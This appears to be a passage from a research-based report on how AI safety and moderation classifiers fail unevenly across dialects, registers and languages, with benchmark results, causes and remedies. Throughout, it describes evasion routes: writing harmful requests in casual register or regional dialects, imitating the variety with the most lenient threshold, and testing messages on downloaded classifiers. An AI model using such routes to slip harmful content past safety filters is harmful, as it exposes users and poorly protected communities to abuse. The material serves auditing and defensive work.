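| Formal | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Casual | 9 of 180 (5%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 21 of 200 (10.5%) |
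| Both registers | 29 of 580 (5%) | 32 of 420 (7.6%) | 61 of 1,000 (6.1%) |

A report by register would give miss rates of 5% and 10.5%, and a report by category would give 5% and 7.6%. Neither would show that the classifier misses 60% of casual texts about weapons. Someone whose goal requires text about weapons can still choose the casual register.

The two reports are consistent with the classifier missing all 20 casual texts about weapons, because it missed 21 casual texts and 32 texts about weapons. In general, if a subgroup has a miss rate of m and a cell makes up a share s of it, the cell's miss rate can be as high as m / s, up to 100%. The totals therefore give less information about rarer combinations.

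In SalamahBench, Abdelnasser and colleagues put 8,270 harmful prompts into Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, sent them to the chatbot Qwen 3.8 27B, and used Qwen3Guard to judge the answers.

| Prompts | Harmful answers, standard Arabic | Harmful answers, regional varieties |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4% | 2.5–3.6% |
| Privacy | 0.2–0.5% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Intellectual property | 3.0% | 17.5–33.1% |

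The increase for intellectual property barely affects the overall rates because only about 166 of the 8,270 prompts concern it. Results broken down only by category would have shown a weakness on intellectual property, but not that it was almost entirely in the regional varieties. These are failures of a chatbot. The size of the overall difference also depended on the judge, and PolyGuard found smaller and less consistent differences.

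Abdelnasser and colleagues find such cells by calculating how much each category changes between standard Arabic and a regional variety, then subtracting the average change over all categories. Like excess error, this measures only relative performance, so an auditor also needs the plain rate of harmful answers. Another chatbot, Karnak 1, gave harmful answers to about 60% of the intellectual property prompts in every variety, yet the measure was negative for that category in all five regional varieties because other categories had worsened more.

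Many cells are too small to interpret. A third chatbot, ALLaM 2, gave harmful answers about suicide and self-harm twice as often in Syrian Arabic (7.3%) as in standard Arabic (3.6%), but only four prompts changed verdict. Abdelnasser and colleagues don't interpret cells with fewer than six changed verdicts, because these can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level even if every change goes the same way.

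Every added dimension multiplies the number of cells, so even a large test set may leave many cells with too few examples. An operator who can't test every combination could start with the most serious harms in the forms that most people can write, since a writer with a fixed goal could most easily use those combinations.

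## Why the gaps arise and what narrows them

Testing can show which dialect, register or subject a classifier handles worst, but the right fix depends on why it fails there. Researchers usually blame four overlapping causes: unfamiliar text, too little training data, unfair labels, or a reliance on words instead of meaning. Adding more dialect text to the training data won't help much if the people labelling it mistake ordinary dialect for abuse.

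### Unfamiliar text

If classifiers make errors on dialect only because it is unusual, random misspellings should cause the same errors. Kim and colleagues tested this on their image prompts. They measured the distance between each standard English prompt and its dialect version using CLIP, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers, with similar texts close together. They then deleted, swapped and replaced random letters in the standard English prompt until the misspelled version was equally far from the original.

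The table shows how each change affected the classifiers, in percentage points relative to standard English.

| Classifier and rate | Variety of English | With dialect | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, false positives | Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| NSFW-T, false positives | African American | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| NSFW-T, detection | African American | +16.5 | −3.8 |
| LatentGuard, detection | African American | +15.1 | −3.6 |
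| LatentGuard, false positives | African American | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| OpenAI, detection | African American | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| OpenAI, detection | Jamaican | −4.6 | −2.8 |

Unfamiliarity can't explain why NSFW-T flagged so much harmless dialect. The classifier gave a harmless description of a boy on a skateboard a score of 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English. How far a text had moved also predicted the errors poorly. Harmless prompts moved about as far in Jamaican English as in Chicano English, but false positives fell in Jamaican English and rose sharply in Chicano English.

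Unfamiliarity explains more of the misses, the errors that matter most for evasion. Typos reduced the OpenAI service's detection about 60% as much as Jamaican English did, and 37% as much as African American English did. Kim and colleagues emphasise the rest of the loss, which they attribute to dialect itself, but both parts matter for evasion because either can let a harmful prompt through.

The split between the two causes is only rough. Typos can garble the words that reveal the harm, while dialect may leave those words intact. The researchers also matched the distances in CLIP, but the model behind OpenAI's service may represent the same texts quite differently. If strangeness were the main cause, developers could train on text with random errors and wouldn't need to collect dialect. The results suggest that this training would help classifiers catch some of the harm they miss but do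 little to reduce false positives.

### Scarce training data

Kim and colleagues tested whether a shortage of dialect data produces a gap by training a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts. They kept the number of training prompts fixed and varied the share in standard English. They put all six versions of each prompt in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier was never tested on a prompt it had been trained on in another dialect. They repeated each test ten times.

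The prompts fall into twelve groups, one for each combination of variety of English and label (harmful or harmless). The last column of the table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the false-positive rates for the dialects and for standard English.

| Standard English in training | Training method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Difference in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
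| 100% | Ordinary | 95.04% | 68.17% | 11.47 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 97.72% | 84.58% | 5.24 |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 98.70% | 90.79% | 3.00 |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 98.73% | 91.50% | 2.93 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.95% | 99.54% | 0.12 |
| One-sixth | Ordinary | 100.00% | 99.95% | 0.00 |

A classifier trained only on standard English was 95% accurate on average but only 68% accurate on its worst group. When dialect made up 1% of the training data, the gap almost disappeared. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so 1% is roughly 42 prompts, or eight per dialect.

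Ordinary training can neglect a rare dialect because it minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on standard English and 2.0 on dialect, and dialect makes up 0.5% of the data. The average loss is

0.995 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 2.0 = 0.1095.

Eliminating every dialect error would lower this by only 0.01. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises

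max over groups g of (average loss in g).

In the example, the highest loss is 2.0, for dialect, so training concentrates on dialect until another group has the highest loss. Balanced sampling is simpler. It still minimizes the average loss but draws each training batch evenly from all the groups, so the few dialect examples come up often. Both methods require developers to know which variety each training text belongs to.

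The version of GroupDRO in this experiment also used balanced batches, so it differed from balanced sampling only in its worst-group objective, which added just 0.7 points to worst-group accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced exposure to the dialects produced nearly all of the improvement. However, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points between runs. If the runs are independent, the 6-point advantage of balanced sampling over ordinary training has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance.

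The experiment doesn't show that balancing the data reduces misses, because the gap was entirely in false positives. On average, detection rates in the dialects never differed from those in standard English by more than 0.07 points. OpenAI's service, by contrast, had more misses in dialect and almost no false positives.

The task may also have been unusually easy. GPT-5.4 had written the harmless prompts by expanding short photo captions with terms for lenses and lighting, while the harmful prompts came from a separate collection. The classifier could have learned to recognise the photographic vocabulary instead of harm. Dialect rewriting obscures some of that vocabulary, which could explain why the errors were false positives. A moderation classifier couldn't rely on such vocabulary in real posts, so it would probably need far more than eight examples per dialect.

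Results from Singapore's government technology agency are closer to real moderation. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained the same small classifier on different sources. The classifier's average F1 was 80.3% when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums, 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5% when trained on both. Local data clearly helped, but some of the difference may be due to quantity, because the final training set contained more than five times as many local comments as public English texts.

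Translation was a poor substitute for local writing. When Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to translate the comments into Malay and Tamil for training, F1 fell. After reading the translations, they suspected the model had removed the toxicity or misunderstood the context. Multilingual guard models may have the same problem, because their training data, according to Sabadin and colleagues, relies heavily on machine translation of English safety texts.

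Platforms have plenty of posts in the languages that outside researchers call under-resourced, but they restrict access to those posts. The specialists Shahid and colleagues interviewed criticised TikTok for limiting research access to the United States and Europe. A Swahili researcher said that the vocabulary of hate in Kenya had changed between the 2007–08 and 2022 elections, and that academics had no data to track the change.

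More data also can't help when software distorts the text before classification. Many systems first reduce words to a stem, so "running" becomes "run". Shahid and colleagues describe a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, that such software wrongly reduces to a word meaning "sprout". A classifier can't recognise the harassment from that stem, however many Tamil examples it has learned from. Fixing this requires a better stemmer or a model that doesn't need one.

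### Biased labels

A classifier trained on plenty of dialect data can still misjudge the dialect if the labels are biased. The best-known evidence is a 2019 study by Sap, Card and colleagues, which Sabadin and colleagues summarise. The study found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators became significantly less likely to label it offensive, so at least part of the problem lay in the labelling.

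In 2022, later work by Sap and colleagues linked the labels to the annotators' beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would tend to flag harmless posts by Black Americans and miss abuse aimed at them, which would help people who post that abuse avoid detection.

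Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found a similar pattern in toxic-bert, an older open classifier. It gave an average toxicity score of 0.28 to 10,000 tweets in African American English and 0.15 to 10,000 in standard English. It flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire attributes the gap to the scarcity of the dialect in the training data, but biased labels could produce the same result. The study treats every tweet as harmless, and the two sets may differ in subject.

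Researchers could separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the amount of dialect data by training a model twice on the same texts, once with the original labels and once with labels from people who know the dialect. Any reduction in the gap would come from the labels, because the texts would be the same.

Hiring labellers who know the dialect removes misunderstandings, but the labellers still disagree. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) had 95 workers who understood Singlish label 11,997 texts, with three workers per text. All three agreed on whether a text was safe only 52.9% of the time. They agreed on self-harm 95.5% of the time but on toxicity only 67.3%. At 0.20 Singapore dollars per label, the workers' pay came to about 7,200 dollars. A large operator could easily afford that, though it would still have to decide what to do when labellers disagree.

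Foo and Khoo instead trained their classifier on labels from three language models whose instructions explained Singlish slang. They kept only the texts on which all three models agreed, about 72% of the total. Where both the models and the workers were unanimous, their labels matched 94.1% of the time, but those texts are the easy ones to label. On disputed texts, the classifier may have learned the models' biases instead of people's.

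Better labels can also make a classifier miss more harmful texts, because a classifier that over-flags a dialect catches more of the harmful texts written in it. Developers who relabel a dialect's harmless texts should therefore also add harmful texts in that dialect, so that the classifier learns to tell the two apart.

### Surface cues and shared thresholds

Classifiers often learn which words appear in abuse without learning what makes a message abusive. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Röttger and colleagues in which four hate-speech classifiers allowed only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Harmless swearing is common, so training data contains many examples of it, whereas friendly uses of slurs are rarer and specific to particular communities.

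A keyword list depends entirely on such cues. Sabadin and colleagues removed very common words from their list before testing it. Restoring those words lowered the miss rate on implicit hate in English from 60.7% to 45.7% but raised the false-positive rate from 52.7% to 70.2%. Much of the hate the list caught contained a group's name, such as "gay", and those names also caused many of the false positives.

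A shared threshold can also make a classifier miss more harmful texts in one language and wrongly flag more harmless texts in another. In an invented example, harmless texts score 0.3 on average in language A and 0.5 in language B, while harmful texts score 0.5 and 0.7. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The classifier ranks texts equally well within each language, with an AUC of 0.76.

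| Thresholds | A: misses | A: false positives | B: misses | B: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 50% | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B | 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% |

At the shared threshold, the classifier leaves speakers of A poorly protected and wrongly flags half of the harmless texts in B. Separate thresholds close both gaps, but the classifier still makes many errors. To reduce both kinds of error at once, it has to rank harmful texts above harmless ones more reliably.

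If coverage or calibration determines how errors vary across languages, the languages with the most false positives should have the fewest misses. Sabadin and colleagues tested this in eleven languages using the rank correlation between false positives and misses, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed. The correlation was −0.91 for the keyword list and −0.73 for the toxicity classifier, which supports the explanation for both. For the small Qwen3Guard it was −0.23, which could easily be chance.

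Across the eleven languages, the correlation between PolyGuard's false-positive rate and its miss rate was +0.24, rising to +0.65 without romanised Hindi, so languages with more false positives tended to have more misses as well. Ten languages are too few for a firm conclusion, but a separate threshold for Arabic can't fix both errors. Lowering it would catch more hate but also raise a false-positive rate that is already the highest of the eleven.

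Sabadin and colleagues propose training and testing classifiers on what a message does. An unknown adult and an older brother planning a surprise party might both ask a child to keep a conversation from their mother. The words are the same, so the classifier needs information about who is writing and what came before. This approach could work across dialects, but it means analysing more private conversation. The researchers haven't tested such a system, and they know of no public test set with pairs like this for grooming, coercion or scams. The earlier attempt to improve detection of hate against women showed that writing a better definition into a language model's instructions isn't enough.

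### Separate thresholds and standardised text

Setting a separate threshold for each variety takes little work because it leaves the model unchanged. However, the operator needs labelled texts in every variety, as well as software that identifies the variety of each incoming message. Separate thresholds work best where the gap comes from poor calibration rather than poor ranking.

Separate thresholds also create a new weakness, because a message made to look like the variety with the highest threshold will get the most lenient treatment, even if the imitation would not fool a native speaker. The risk is smaller between languages such as French and Portuguese, which software can usually tell apart, than between dialects that share most of their words. Setting thresholds by dialect would also require the operator to infer something about users' backgrounds that the users never chose to disclose.

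An operator could instead have a language model rewrite every message in standard English, then run the classifier on the rewritten version. In the back-translation check by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's service nearly always classified a prompt and its back-translation the same way, which is indirect evidence that this could work. Rewriting would probably recover most of the detection lost in dialect, but it would not raise detection above the rate in standard English, which was only 30% for that service.

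This is a favourable test, because one language model was undoing another's imitation of dialect. Real slang and mixed language would be harder to rewrite. A separate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the harmful prompts slightly milder on average after the round trip in all five dialects, by at most 0.06 on a five-point scale. Every model the researchers could use refused to translate 13 of the 23,080 prompts. All 13 were extreme, so an operator would have to make sure that a refusal didn't let the message through.

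Standardising messages before classification could raise or lower the false positive rate. A classifier that over-flags African American English might make fewer mistakes on standardised text, but a rewrite could also turn a friendly use of a reclaimed word into an insult. Rewriting also requires running a capable model on every message. That model could classify the messages itself, so rewriting makes most sense where an existing classifier has to stay in place.

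### Locally built classifiers

LionGuard, the Singlish classifier by Foo and Khoo, caught 81% of harmful texts at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 56% for OpenAI's service, but its precision was lower (63% against 74%). For every 100 harmful texts, LionGuard caught 25 more but wrongly flagged about 48 harmless texts instead of 20. It also did better on a measure that covers all thresholds (0.819 against 0.675), so its advantage didn't come only from flagging more texts.

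The comparison favours LionGuard, partly because the same language models labelled both its training data and the test data. In addition, 87% of the texts marked unsafe were in a "toxic" category that includes rudeness and profanity. OpenAI's service has no equivalent category, so some of the texts it missed were probably ones that its own policy allows.

LionGuard 2, which the Singapore government uses, shows how little computation it now takes to train a classifier on local language. An OpenAI model converts each text into numbers, and a small classifier trained on about 26,000 texts uses them to classify the text. Retraining takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. In a pilot test, adapting Llama Guard 3 to the same task took 16 hours on a specialised chip and gave similar accuracy. Fast retraining helps a classifier keep up with changing slang, provided that someone keeps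 collecting and labelling new texts.

On RabakBench's Singlish texts, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1%, while the best of the other systems tested scored 69.6%. However, a system that flagged every text in that set would score about 87%, and Tan and colleagues don't report LionGuard 2's false-positive rate there. Some of the team also helped make RabakBench, and LionGuard 2 uses the same harm categories, which gives it an advantage on this benchmark. Random changes to letters and punctuation lowered LionGuard 2's score by 1.5 points and that of OpenAI's service by 11.8, but those changes were not designed to fool either system.

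LionGuard 2 did not close the gap in every local language. It scored 66.6% in Tamil, below Google's Model Armor at 73.4%. Every embedding model that Tan and colleagues tried for converting text into numbers did poorly in Tamil, so a local classifier can inherit a weakness from a foreign component. The classifier can also stop working properly when the supplier updates that component.

Local training data must include harmless texts. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests in Singlish. Leaving harmless examples out of the last stage of training raised wrongful refusals from 1.0% to 30.6%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 99%. HaloGuard's developers had a similar problem with their classifier after training it on translations of harmful texts only.

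Local developers may also struggle to pay for this work. Some developers Shahid and colleagues interviewed said that large technology companies wanted their tools and datasets only if they were free. These developers have an interest in being paid, but the Singapore project had government funding and years of local forum posts, which many of them lack.

### Combining classifiers

An operator can catch more harmful messages by flagging any message that either of two classifiers flags, provided the two miss different texts. In romanised Hindi, the toxicity classifier tested by Sabadin and colleagues missed 18.6% of implicit hate and the larger Qwen3Guard missed 77.1%, so together they would miss at most 18.6%. But the toxicity classifier alone flagged 57.7% of the harmless texts, so the pair would flag at least that many and could flag up to 77.6%.

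Flagging a message only when both classifiers label it hateful would reduce false positives to 19.9% or less, but would miss at least 77.1% of hateful messages. Combining classifiers works well only if each is fairly accurate and their errors seldom coincide. The operator has to measure both accuracy and error overlap in each subgroup.

### Attack tests and human reviewers

Attack tests for each subgroup show whether a repair to the classifier has worked. Tan and colleagues had native speakers compile 391 difficult cases, which confirmed the weakness in Tamil. A developer can add the cases that get past the classifier to its training data, but should then test on new ones, since the classifier may have learned only those particular texts. The test also needs harmless controls in the same form. Average results aren't a sufficient check, because adversarial training can improve them while making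 the weakest class easier to attack.

Platforms can also have native speakers review live messages. Sabadin and colleagues recommend this for uncertain cases in poorly served languages, instead of automatic action. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language they tested, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling hateful from harmless texts. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators themselves had called 55% of the harmless texts hateful.

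Reviewing uncertain cases mostly reduces false positives. If the classifier confidently passes a harmful message, no reviewer will read it. To find such misses, the operator has to give reviewers both a random sample of passed messages and the messages that users report. This is slow when harmful messages are rare. If 1% of passed messages are harmful, a reviewer has to read 1,000 to find about ten. Sampling more heavily from subgroups where the classifier is known to be weak would make better use of reviewers' time.

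Reviewing content can also harm moderators. Shahid and colleagues point to earlier research on low-paid moderators in Africa, Asia and Latin America, which found that companies hid the nature of the work when recruiting and avoided responsibility for the psychological harm. An operator that moves more of its moderation to native speakers will have to pay for their psychological care in addition to their wages.

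### Signals from repeated attempts

An evader who doesn't know which form of a message the classifier catches least reliably has to experiment, so the operator can look for accounts that keep triggering the classifier. This works even if the classifier misses some versions of a message. It fails against people who test their messages on a downloaded copy of the classifier, and is much weaker against those who spread their attempts over many accounts.

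Restricting users by a simple count of flags would make existing unfairness worse. At its default threshold, NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% of those in African American English. Suppose a service restricts anyone with at least three flags in ten messages. If the errors are independent, a person who writes only harmless messages has a 20% chance of restriction in standard English and 68% in African American English, so the gap between the dialects grows from 17 percentage points per message to 48 per person.

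Counting reworded versions of one blocked message would be more precise than counting all flags. But people whose harmless messages are wrongly blocked will often rephrase them too, so a person should review the versions before any penalty. If many blocked messages pass after being reworded in the same register, the operator also has good reason to test the classifier on that register.

### Publishing the gaps

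Publishing error rates by subgroup can put pressure on an operator to fix its classifier, but it can also guide people trying to evade it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their own study carries this risk, but argue that disclosure does more good than secrecy because the failures affect whole dialect communities. They released all their text prompts but withheld the generated images. Sabadin and colleagues want developers to publish both error rates for every language and dialect. They also want regulators to require risk assessments that report performance by language.

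One reason to publish a classifier's accuracy for each dialect is that an overall figure hides the differences between them. A customer can't sensibly choose a moderation service for Arabic-speaking users from an overall figure, and a community that complains about abuse can't show that the service protects it less well than other communities. The developer may not know either if nobody has tested the classifier in that community's dialect.

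The case for secrecy is that a published table spares evaders the effort of finding a weak form. Without the table, they often pick the wrong form and leave a record of flagged messages, as in the earlier example of probing ten forms. Security researchers often tell a developer about a flaw privately and publish after the repair. That works less well when the repair means collecting and labelling months of new data, or when the classifier is available for download, because the developer can't update every existing copy.

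How much protection comes from keeping error rates secret depends on the classifier. Anyone can test a downloaded model without being detected, so withholding its error rates mostly hides them from ordinary users. Secrecy could do more to protect a closed service that blocks accounts after a few attempts. But closed services are also the hardest for outsiders to check, so publishing their error rates matters most for accountability.

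Operators can reduce this conflict by choosing what to publish. Miss rates and false-positive rates for each subgroup, along with the number of texts tested, are enough to compare services and show who is poorly protected. An evader could use these figures to choose a dialect or register, but not to tell how likely a particular rewritten message is to pass. The harmful texts that the classifier missed would help an evader more, so operators could share them only with auditors and researchers who need to check the results. European law already requires large platforms to report accuracy in each official EU language, but whether they should publish the same figures for dialects, registers and harm categories is still an open question.
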